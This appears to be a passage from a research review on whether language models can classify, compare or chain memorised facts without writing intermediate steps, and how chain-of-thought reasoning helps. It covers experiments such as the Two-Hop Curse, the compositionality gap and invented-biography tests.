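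Giving the number of a month amounts to translation, because each month has its own answer. Allen-Zhu and Li call it a rephrasing of the stored fact and treat it as the one kind of question that the models learn well. A plausible explanation for the gap is that the answer "28" identifies the major as Communications, so the network can learn to connect that answer to one stored value, whereas "3" fits twenty unrelated majors. Training can also push the model to memorise an answer for each person in the training set instead of learning a rule that works for other people. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

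### Practice at recall

To test whether the models failed because they were unused to retrieving attributes on request, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated every test with models they had first fine-tuned to answer plain questions such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" This raised accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4% on parity with 10,000 people and made no real difference on ranking majors with 50,000 people (53.6% against 53.9%).

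They conclude that this practice has little effect, which is true of most tasks but not all. With 50,000 people, it raised accuracy on subtracting months from 67.2% to 78.1%. In a Llama model of the same size, it raised accuracy on ranking months from 64.3% to 82.9%. Practice at retrieving one fact seems to help somewhat when a question requires two, at least for months.

### A second hop that is a rule

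Classifying a memorised attribute is in effect a two-hop question in which the second hop applies a rule instead of retrieving another stored fact. Models still have trouble with it, which suggests that the difficulty lies in passing the first result to the second step. If chaining failed only because the second fact was hard to retrieve, models should have almost no trouble with classification.

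A low score could also mean that the small models never found the rule, because they had read nothing about even and odd months before fine-tuning and had to work it out from answers about particular people. A variant of the experiment tested this by naming the month first in half of the training answers ("October. Yes"), so the model could see which months went with which answer. After training on 10,000 people, the model scored 94.2% when it wrote the month before answering, so it had learned the rule. When it answered directly, it scored 80.3%, only a few points better than the model that had never seen a month written out. For the remainders of majors, the corresponding scores were 86.4% and 24.1%. These models had the fact and the rule, but could not reliably combine them without writing the fact out first.

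To compare Dorrit Payne's birth month with Ivo Marsh's, the model must look up both. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do them at the same time, then combine the results and apply a single rule to the pair. Classification also consists of a lookup followed by a single rule, so comparison takes more lookups but no more sequential steps.

A rough calculation suggests that needing a second lookup doesn't account for all of the extra errors. Suppose a model either has the right month available for a rule to use or guesses. The parity score of 95.3% then implies that it has the month about 91% of the time, so it should have both months about 82% of the time. With guessing on the rest, it should score about 92% on ranking months and 84% on subtracting them, but it scored 85.6% and 67.2%. Either the larger rules are harder to learn, or the network loses something when it combines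 two values. Some small transformers do learn to compare stored attributes without written steps after very long training, so the architecture is capable of the task.

### GPT-4 and the birthdays of the famous

GPT-4 could already tell even months from odd ones, so it didn't have to discover the rule when Allen-Zhu and Li tested it on birthdays. They reused the 4,779 people from their Wikipedia test of inverse search, and GPT-4 could give nearly all of their birth dates. Asked to say "yes or no concisely" whether each person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance.

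GPT-4 did better when it had to say which of two people was born earlier:

| Birth years | Chance | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 51.0% | 71.1% |
| 1900–1910 | 54.5% | 52.3% |

The last score is slightly below chance, but with about 1,000 pairs the difference is within sampling error. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that accuracy depends on how many relevant examples GPT-4 saw in training. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 might have scored 71.1% or even 81.6% using only a rough sense of when each person lived, without using anyone's birth date. If births are spread evenly, two people born between 1900 and 1950 are about 17 years apart on average, so a rough sense is often enough to compare them. It is almost useless for two people born between 1900 and 1910, who are less than 4 years apart on average.

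According to Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-4 can determine whether the sum of two numbers from 1 to 12 is even without writing the sum down, so the failures are not due to a general weakness at unwritten arithmetic. Those numbers are in the prompt, whereas the birth month is stored in the weights.

### Later models and their shortcuts

Allen-Zhu and Li again report only that their individual counterexamples still hold for Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. This doesn't show how often these models get classification and comparison wrong.

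The evidence is better for smaller models. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights on questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They used ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the populations of cities, with up to 1,000 entities for each. They also asked each model for the numerical values and worked out which answer those values implied.

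The answers implied by the models' numbers were consistently and substantially more accurate than the models' direct answers. Comparison accuracy was barely above chance for the smallest models and rose with size. The accuracy of the numbers did not always rise with it, since Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models that compared better.

Instead, the models relied partly on superficial cues. Lehmann and colleagues built a set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. The order of the two names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity came in the position the model favoured. Models also tended to choose the more famous entity, and the one whose name is closer in meaning to words like "longest". For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula based on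 these cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers did. The 32-billion-weight models' choices matched their numbers more often, especially when those numbers were accurate or far apart. When the Qwen3 models reasoned in writing first, their choices matched their numbers more often, but still not always.

These shortcuts help to explain why models do better on real facts than on invented ones. Famous cities tend to be larger, so a model can compare the sizes of real cities fairly well without using their stored populations. An invented person's name gives no clue to how lucky their major is, and scores on such questions stay near chance until the training set is enormous. An above-chance score on real entities is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared two stored values.

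Recent models have become better in general at working without written steps. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and reports that the best of them can reliably track data over five or six hops. Tracking data is a different skill from classifying or comparing attributes learned in training, and there appear to be no published figures on how well the strongest models of 2026 do the latter.

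## Can a model chain two stored facts without writing down the link?

In a two-hop question, the second step is to look up another fact rather than apply a rule. To name the city where Dorrit Payne's employer has its head office, a model has to recall that Payne works for Halvard Tools and that Halvard Tools has its head office in Corran. Without a chain of thought, it has to do both in the single pass that produces the answer.

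Whether a model can chain two facts without writing down the link affects how people can correct and oversee it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that a model may store the answers to two-hop questions as separate facts instead of working them out. If so, correcting an outdated fact in the model will leave the answers that depend on it unchanged. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, were more interested in oversight, because an AI agent that cannot reason without writing would have to make its plans in text, where people can read them.

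### The compositionality gap

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly. Suppose a model answers both single-hop questions correctly for 500 out of 1,000 two-hop questions. If it gets 200 of those 500 two-hop questions right, the gap is 300 out of 500, or 60%. The other 500 are excluded because the model missed at least one of their single-hop questions.

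Papers do not always use the same denominator for the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it as a proportion of examples. If that means all 1,000 questions, the same model has a gap of 30%.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. As the models grew, they improved faster on single-hop questions than on two-hop ones, so the gap did not shrink. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found the same gap in newer models, mainly versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Their tasks included naming the capital of the country that contains a given park and giving the birth year of a book's author.

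### Looking for the hidden first step

A wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed, so Yang and colleagues looked inside three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts from facts in Wikidata, a public database, covering 52 combinations of relations. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They paired each prompt with a one-hop version that names the bridge entity, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

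To study the first hop, from the song to its singer, researchers took the model's internal vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as the last layer normally does. They used the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly the model was recalling him. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed the relation to give "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model recalls who sang the song, the original phrase should give the higher probability, whereas without such recall it would do so about half the time.

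To study the second hop, they adjusted the same vector slightly in the direction that strengthens the recall of Stevie Wonder. If the model uses the bridge entity to find the mother, its predictions for the two-hop prompt should move closer to its predictions for the one-hop partner. The chance level is again 50%. These are the results at the best layer of each model:

| Test | Chance | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
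|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 50% | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 50% | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The largest model identified the singer more often than the smaller ones, but it was no better at using the singer's identity to complete the prompt. This would explain why the compositionality gap does not close as models grow. When Yang and colleagues required success on both tests with the relation changed, the smallest model passed on 38% of prompts and the largest on 43%, compared with 25% by chance.

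The tests behind these percentages record only whether a score went up, however slightly, so a prompt can pass both even if the model answers it wrongly. The tests may also miss some reasoning, because Yang and colleagues followed one layer at a time and a network could spread the two steps over several layers and positions.

Results also differed widely between types of question. For the largest model, 34 of the 52 combinations scored above 80% on the first hop when the song (or its equivalent) was changed, but only 5 did so on the second. Two of the combinations with the most consistent evidence were the president of the country with a given anthem and the anthem of the country with a given capital. The bridge entity in both is a country, and an ordinary encyclopedia article on a country gives its capital, anthem and president together, so the model may have learned to connect these particular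 facts during training.

### Natural facts and their shortcuts

Tests of models' answers show equally uneven results. Balesni and colleagues gave real-world two-hop questions to nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families, all at or near the frontier in 2024. They counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. The models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories when they answered without writing out the steps, but had at least some success in most categories when they wrote them out.

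Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models succeed without written steps when pretraining documents mentioned the two facts together. In those cases the model may not be chaining anything. For example, texts about the Louvre often mention Paris, so a model asked "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is?" can answer "Paris" by association, without retrieving France. A right answer to a question about natural facts is therefore weaker evidence that a model can chain facts than a wrong answer is that it can't, as it was for comparisons of famous cities.

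Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tried to remove the easiest shortcuts. They drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with 200 of each length. They discarded chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent entities, which rules out the Louvre question, or in which a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one, as Oxford does in "University of Oxford". For each model, they kept only the chains for which it could answer every single-hop question.

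In reported tests with reasoning switched off, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly. The models knew every fact involved, so their compositionality gap, the share of questions they missed despite knowing the facts, was 36% to 63%. With four or more hops, no model was right more than 12% of the time, and at six hops accuracy was 2% to 6%.

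Accuracy fell faster than it would if errors accumulated at a constant rate per join. A two-hop question has one join between facts and a four-hop question has three. If the best model made each join 64% of the time, it would make all three 26% of the time, more than twice the highest four-hop score. This may be because some two-hop answers still relied on shortcuts. The filters remove direct links that Wikidata records, but two entities can appear together on many web pages without such a link.

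The models did much better with the same chains in the prompt. To stop them from using memory, Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly, and each answered at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. The other two models were at chance by six hops.

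Accuracy rose further when the prompt stated the facts under their real names. The models then scored 36% to 71% at six hops, where they had scored almost zero from memory alone. They may have used what they knew to rule out unlikely answers, such as a birthplace on the wrong continent. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from chaining that draws on both the prompt and memory.

Detkov and colleagues tested only open models. *Think Fast* reports five or six hops for closed models, but that figure doesn't measure how well they chain stored facts. Kimi's results show that a model may follow three links in the prompt nearly every time and still fail to follow two from memory.

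### 693 invented couples

To rule out shortcuts altogether, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 sets of facts, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

The models learned the two facts of each set from separate question-answer pairs. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once with a written intermediate step and once with the city alone, to encourage the models to learn to chain the facts. For the other 243 sets, the models saw only the single facts in training and were tested on the two-hop questions. Each question-answer pair was written in 30 wordings, which brought the training data to 68,580 pairs.

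Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the test questions when they could write out the intermediate step, so they could use the facts they had learned. When they had to answer with only the name of a city, their accuracy was at chance, which for Llama meant zero correct answers.

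The loss showed no sign of partial learning either. Throughout training, the Llama and Qwen models had almost the same loss on the correct cities as on cities shuffled among the questions. The models had learned that the answer should be one of the cities in the dataset, but not which city went with which question.

The 450 worked examples had no more effect on chaining than the both-orders facts had on the reversal curse. They may have taught chaining poorly because training fully rewards a model for memorising the answers. A model can memorise that the answer to the question about Russ's spouse is Showing, just as it memorises any other fact. Each spouse appeared in only one two-hop question, so the answers were easy to memorise.

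Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the two facts into layers in the right order and, in other experiments, rewarding the model for representing the spouse internally. Neither change produced correct answers. On this evidence, they proposed that current language models cannot combine separately learned facts at all without chain of thought, a failure they called the "Two-Hop Curse".

### Facts that meet in a document or a prompt

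The failure depended on keeping the two facts apart. In a second experiment, each training document stated both facts: "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Llama 3 8B Instruct could then answer some of the two-hop questions without writing down the link. When Balesni and colleagues put unrelated text between the two sentences, accuracy could drop, depending on the kind and amount of text, but the loss on correct answers always stayed better than chance.

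They count this as latent two-hop reasoning, but their own explanation casts doubt on that. They note that when a document mentions Russ before Showing, Russ directly predicts Showing. The model can then learn to link the person to the city without using the spouse, much as it can skip France in the question about the Louvre. The experiment shows that placing related facts together helps a model answer questions about them, but not that the model passes through the bridge entity.

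Llama also answered some questions without any fine-tuning when the facts were in the prompt. The prompt contained the two facts it needed and the facts from ten other sets, all in random order. Here the model cannot have learned a direct link beforehand. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this task is easier because attention can reach both facts in the text, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its MLP blocks.

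Even so, models don't acquire this ability early. A later paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, pretrained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Three sentences in the prompt gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-weight transformers came closest, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text surrounded the facts.

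These were base models, which had no training after pretraining. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, which are far larger and have had further training, answered every two-hop question of this general kind. So models seem to learn to chain facts given in the prompt when they have suitable data and are large enough. The paper therefore recommends that developers include examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

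The format of the facts matters too. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. When asked to name a point directly connected to a given one, three of the largest models were right 99% to 100% of the time. When asked for a point exactly two steps away, they were right only 9% to 40% of the time, while guessing at random would be right about one time in seven. The other 12 models showed the same pattern. The two-step task is harder than following two named relations because a point has about three connections on average and the model must rule out a shorter route.

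### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni, Korbak and Evans later revised their paper and retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, mainly because of a new experiment in which only one of the two facts was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model had already learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language.

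Each of the 17 datasets of this kind contained about 20 invented facts and questions on two to four attributes of the real entities, for a total of 63 question types. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without writing anything down, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. Its loss was also much lower on the correct answers than on random ones.

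Nobody had written about Nadia before the experiment, so no document could have connected her with Odersky. The model must have combined two facts that it learned separately, which the "curse" was supposed to rule out. The revised paper drops that claim and concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning. It also cites Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found real two-hop circuits alongside shortcuts.

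The ability is still weak. The model knew the second fact in about 65% of cases, so if all its correct two-hop answers came from those cases, it connected the two facts in 31% of them. That implies a compositionality gap of roughly 69%, slightly above the range that Detkov and colleagues found for much larger models. The real gap could be a little different, because attributes with few possible values are easier to guess.

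The model could use the invented facts about Nadia, even though it learned them in fine-tuning. A general difficulty with using fine-tuned facts therefore does not fully explain the contrast with the fully invented facts. The revised paper reports that differences in learning rate, length of training and number of wordings did not account for the contrast either, and it leaves the question open.

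### Is the failure an artefact of fine-tuning?

The mixed experiment raises the possibility that fine-tuning caused the earlier failure. If at least one of the facts has to come from pretraining, the 693 couples were an unfair test because they appear only in a fine-tuning dataset. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by pretraining models from scratch on invented facts.

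They rebuilt Allen-Zhu and Li's 100,000 synthetic biographies, with five reworded and shuffled versions per person, and gave each person one friend and one enemy to allow questions such as "When was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and nobody has a friend or enemy in the other group. The pretraining text could connect two facts for people in one group, but it stated only single facts for people in the other, held-out group.

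When trained on single facts alone, a small GPT-2 model with 124 million weights answered 97% of single-hop questions about the held-out group after fine-tuning, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions about the first group to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8% on that group but left it at 1% on the held-out group. Models with 354 million and 774 million weights did no better on the held-out group. So the failure also occurs when a model learns every fact in pretraining.

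In the first group, the model named the right friend only 86% of the time, below its overall single-hop average, because it had to pick one person from a very large set. These errors would reduce two-hop accuracy somewhat, but not to 1%.

For the first group, Karmim and colleagues then added text that combined two facts. Some sentences named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and some left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). They also wrote the same information as structured triples, similar to database entries. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

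| Extra pretraining text | Single-hop, first group | Two-hop, first group | Two-hop when both single facts are right, first group | Two-hop, held-out group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 96% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 83% | 54% | 49% | 1% |
| Triples that leave the friend out | 96% | 71% | 51% | 1% |
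| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 99% | 76% | 60% | 1% |

Karmim and colleagues tried nine mixtures of training text, and none helped the model combine facts about the held-out people. They repeated the mixtures with a Llama-style model of the same size and got the same result. Text that combined facts made up 70% of the training data in most of these runs, so a shortage of such examples probably doesn't explain the failure. In several runs, the extra text reduced recall of single facts about the held-out people, but even when recall remained intact, the model could not combine the facts.

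The fourth column suggests that the first group did not reach 76% by chaining facts. A model that finds the friend and then the friend's birthplace should do best when it knows both facts, but these models did worse than their overall average in those cases. The model in the last row could name the right friend only 60% of the time but answered 76% of the two-hop questions correctly, so many of its answers cannot have depended on knowing who the friend was.

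A more natural reading is that the models had memorised many of the two-hop answers as separate facts. The sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already contains the answer, so a model can learn it without identifying Delia Crane. This would also explain why sentences that do name her didn't help by themselves, since the model could learn to predict Ashford from her name. Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the extra text taught associations for particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions about the same people stayed at 1% to 2% throughout.

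Karmim and colleagues argue that latent two-hop reasoning requires exposure to combined facts during pretraining. Their experiments support this for small models and two relations. The claim is less certain for large models, which are trained on long natural documents where related facts often appear close together. They acknowledge that such text might have the same effect as explicit two-hop examples. The model that connected Nadia with Odersky had certainly not been trained on any combined fact about her.

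### It depends on the second fact

A more precise condition comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, who trained an eight-layer transformer on symbols instead of sentences. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, and every entity has 20 such facts. The model trained on all the single facts, but it saw two-hop combinations made from only some of them. Call those facts practised and the rest unpractised. Zhang and colleagues then tested the model on combinations that were not in the training data:

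| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The first row shows that a transformer can learn to combine facts, not only memorise the combinations it has seen. At first it only memorised them, and its accuracy on new combinations rose only with much further training. In this dataset, about 20 facts on average lead to each entity, so a second fact used in the training combinations can appear in many of them. Learning to chain would help a model that otherwise had to memorise all of these separately more than it would help one that saw each spouse in a single two-hop question.

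The other rows may explain why the two experiments of Balesni, Korbak and Evans had different results. For the 243 invented couples in the test, both facts were unpractised, as in the last row. Nadia's favourite language was also an unpractised fact, but it was the first fact in the chain. The second, that Odersky created Scala, came from pretraining, and the pretraining data probably included text that refers to Scala indirectly and then names its creator. This resembles the second row, where chaining works.

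This explanation is inferred from a small model that was not trained on natural language, and the Nadia experiment did not measure how often pretraining had combined the real facts. Experimenters could test the explanation by reversing the order, so that the first fact is real and the second is invented. If the explanation is right, the model should fail. For example, a model fine-tuned on the invented fact that Martin Odersky keeps a parrot called Biscuit should be able to name the parrot when asked about Odersky, but not when asked about the creator of Scala.

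The same idea applies to longer chains, which take much more practice to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn all three, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Presenting the shorter chains first reduced this requirement but did not eliminate it. If the data large models need grows in a similar way, ordinary text would have to contain a great many combinations of four facts before they could answer four-hop questions from memory. That would be consistent with the scores of 12% or less that Detkov and colleagues found on four-hop questions.

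## Does chain-of-thought reasoning repair these failures?

Writing out intermediate steps repairs classification and comparison almost completely, and it repairs most two-hop failures if the model has learned both facts. It does much less for reversal and inverse search. Most of these results can be explained by the fact that writing helps when a question breaks down into forward lookups the model can already do. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input on the next pass, so it can start another lookup from a fact it has just retrieved.

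### Writing the attribute first

Allen-Zhu and Li used their mixture of direct answers and answers that name the stored attribute first for comparisons as well as classification. One question asks how much luckier Anya Briar Forger's major is than that of Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg, another invented person. The answer with attributes is "Communications; Music. -71." A marker in the prompt determined whether the model wrote the attributes or answered directly, so the same model could take the test both ways. These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

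| Question | Trained only on direct answers | Mixed training, attributes written at test | Mixed training, direct answer at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A's birth month later than B's? | 85.6% | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Remainder of the major's score divided by 5 | 31.6% | 99.3% | 34.2% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 53.9% | 99.6% | 55.0% |
| A's score minus B's | 1.1% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

Training on written steps hardly improves direct answers, as the last column shows. These models were at a slight disadvantage because the mixed training contained only half as many direct answers. But more direct answers would probably not have helped much, since ranking majors directly remained hard even with 2.5 million training samples.

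When the model writes the attributes, its accuracy depends mostly on whether it writes the right ones. After training on 10,000 people, it wrote the right birth month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified the right month correctly and guessed whenever the month was wrong, it would answer the question about even months correctly 91.0% + 9.0% × 50% = 95.5% of the time. The actual figure was 94.2%.

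To make a comparison reliably, the model must get two attributes right. When ranking majors, the model trained on 10,000 people wrote the right major 86.2% of the time, so it should have had both right in about 74% of cases. If it guessed on the rest, its expected accuracy would be 87%, close to the actual 88.8%.

The same calculation overestimates accuracy at subtracting the scores of two majors when the model has trained on only 10,000 people. The model wrote the right major 82.5% of the time, which predicts an accuracy of 68%, but it scored only 21.6%. Writing the right majors was probably not enough because the model had not yet learned the second step. The written text includes the majors but not their scores, so the model still has to look up both scores and subtract them in one pass. After training on 50,000 people, it had learned to do this, and its accuracy of 98.4% almost matched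 the predicted 98.6%.

Writing out the month and day should also help a model that can give a person's full birth date but not the year alone. If the model writes "October 2" first, the year follows the same words that always came before it in training.

GPT-4 benefited from chain-of-thought reasoning without special training. In examples from Allen-Zhu and Li, it correctly classified and compared the birth dates of real people once it had written the dates out. Allen-Zhu and Li don't report how often this works.

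### Naming the bridge entity

Balesni and colleagues trained models on facts about 693 invented couples. The models scored at chance when they answered two-hop questions directly, but got most of them right when they first wrote out the intermediate fact. A typical answer was "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." By the time the model has to name the city, Hay's name is already in the text, so the model only has to recall where Hay was born.

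Written steps are also easier to teach. Training makes each token of an example answer more probable, and a written-out answer includes the spouse's name. The model therefore gets feedback on the first hop as well as the second. A direct answer contains only the city, so it gives no feedback on the first hop.

The benefit varied by model. With written steps, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service is the cause, because an earlier study found that GPT-4o generalised less well than GPT-4o-mini when the service was used to teach them new facts.

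Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap, found that ordinary chain of thought narrows it and that a prompting method called self-ask narrows it further. The self-ask prompt contains worked examples that split a question into follow-up questions and answer each one before giving the final answer. If a user asks where Dorrit Payne's employer has its head office, a model that follows this pattern first writes "Which company does Dorrit Payne work for?" and answers "Halvard Tools". It then writes and answers "Where does Halvard Tools have its head office?", which is a forward lookup like the first question.

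### No forward path to the name

Reversal is different because there may be no series of forward lookups that ends in the right name. Asked "Who works for Halvard Tools?", a model can write that the company has its head office in Corran, along with anything else it has learned about the company or the city. But if every training sentence about Dorrit Payne puts her name first, none of these facts leads to her. Extra clues, such as her birth month, don't help, because they also come after her name in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li report that accuracy on inverse search stayed near zero whatever the prompt.

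In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether a model can learn to use stored facts better by reasoning at length in writing. They started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model already trained to reason in writing, and fine-tuned it on invented facts. They then gave it a few worked examples of how to search its memory, written by another Gemini model that had been shown the answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its reasoning ended in a correct answer.

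One of their datasets describes 350 categories with invented names, arranged in small hierarchies. If real words replaced the invented ones, a typical fact would be "dogs are a type of mammal". The tests included three kinds of question:

- A syllogism combines two facts. If dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, then dogs are warm-blooded.
- A non-strict reversal has another route to the answer. For instance, the training text might not state that mammals include dogs, but might state that mammals include carnivores and that carnivores include dogs.
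- A strict reversal has no other route, so the model has to turn the original fact around.

The reasoning model did about as well on syllogisms as a model with the whole training set in its prompt, and it also did well on non-strict reversals. On strict reversals, it did far worse than the model with the training set in its prompt. The results were similar for a second set of categories that Chaudhry and colleagues had left out of the reinforcement learning. They also applied reinforcement learning to models that answered without writing out their reasoning. These models did worse on the syllogisms and non-strict reversals, so the reward alone does not explain the improvement.

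This is the most direct test of the rule, because the strict and non-strict questions both require a reversal, and the same model answered both after the same training. The questions differed in whether a forward route existed, and the model did much better when there was one.

### An index on both sides of the text

Even when a fact appears in only one order in the training data, a model may be able to recall it in the other order by using information from other text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by first writing the given verse's number, such as 9:5, then subtracting one to get 9:4 and reciting that verse.

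In this procedure, the model goes from the text of a verse to its number, from that number to the one before, and from the new number to the text of the preceding verse, so it never has to recall a verse directly from the one after it. This works because the web contains many copies of the Bible, and verse numbers appear both before and after the text they belong to. The sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* are not numbered in this way, and GPT-4 could hardly ever supply the sentence that came before a given one.

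Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents before training on them. They illustrate the Bible method with an example but don't measure how often it succeeds. The method also requires the text to already contain an index. A staff number could serve as the index for Dorrit Payne, but only if some documents lead from Halvard Tools to her number and others from the number to her name.

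### Proposing names and checking them

A model can also propose names and recall facts about each until it finds one that fits the description. Each check is a forward lookup, from name to description. Multiple-choice questions allow the same strategy, with the names already listed in the question.

Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash this strategy and tested the model on the fictitious celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. The test covered 30 of the dataset's 120 names, which the model had seen only in text that put the name before the description. During fine-tuning, they also had the model practise writing a random name from the dataset. Otherwise it might never have proposed some of the names, since it had not learned to produce them.

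A fine-tuned model that answered without reasoning failed, even with 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model got some questions right and improved with more attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt was still low and below that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

In one successful case, the question described "the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken". The model listed more than 20 names with a description of each. It rejected many people, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, before it reached Dominic Mullins and recalled that he was the diver. It then checked several more people, including another free-diver, who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, before settling on Mullins.

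In the same reasoning, the model mistakenly credited one mystery series to two authors and the discovery of one ancient city to two archaeologists, although each description in the dataset belongs to one person. A similar mistake about the diver could have led it to reject the right name or accept a wrong one. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the low accuracy partly to this unreliable checking and partly to the model's inability to check a name it never proposes.

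Proposing names also takes more writing as the number of candidates grows. For the 100,000 people in the synthetic biographies, a model that wrote 20 words about each would write about a million words on average before reaching the right one. The strategy becomes practical when the question narrows the list of candidates. A model asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is might find Tom Cruise by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, but it would be less likely to succeed if her son were an obscure accountant.

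### Reasoning models and real facts

Models that reason at length recover many real facts when the question reverses them. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and by 12 on direct ones, so the gap between them almost closed. The gap also narrowed in most of the other models.

Reasoning mainly helped models recall facts they had already stored. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as known if a model could answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. With reasoning, models trained to reason knew 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but did not know without it, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

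Prompting for a chain of thought worked less well for models not trained to reason. Gemma 3 models became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently. This suggests that the written steps made their guesses more varied without improving recall much. Calderon and colleagues caution that the models also differ in size and training data, so the lack of reasoning training may not fully explain the difference.

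GPT-5 may have seen many of these facts in both orders during training, so these results don't show that it can reverse a fact it saw in only one. It may also have proposed candidates and checked them, which is easier when the answer is described as a "famous band" than when it is one of 120 invented names. Chaudhry and colleagues controlled the order of the training text, so their much weaker result is better evidence about facts that appeared in only one order.

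### Why simple questions benefit too

Reasoning also helps with plain forward lookups. The rule does not obviously predict this, because a single lookup has no parts to write out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions, almost all of which required only one fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B all did better with reasoning. When the models were allowed up to 100 attempts at a question, reasoning led them to correct answers that they almost never gave without it.

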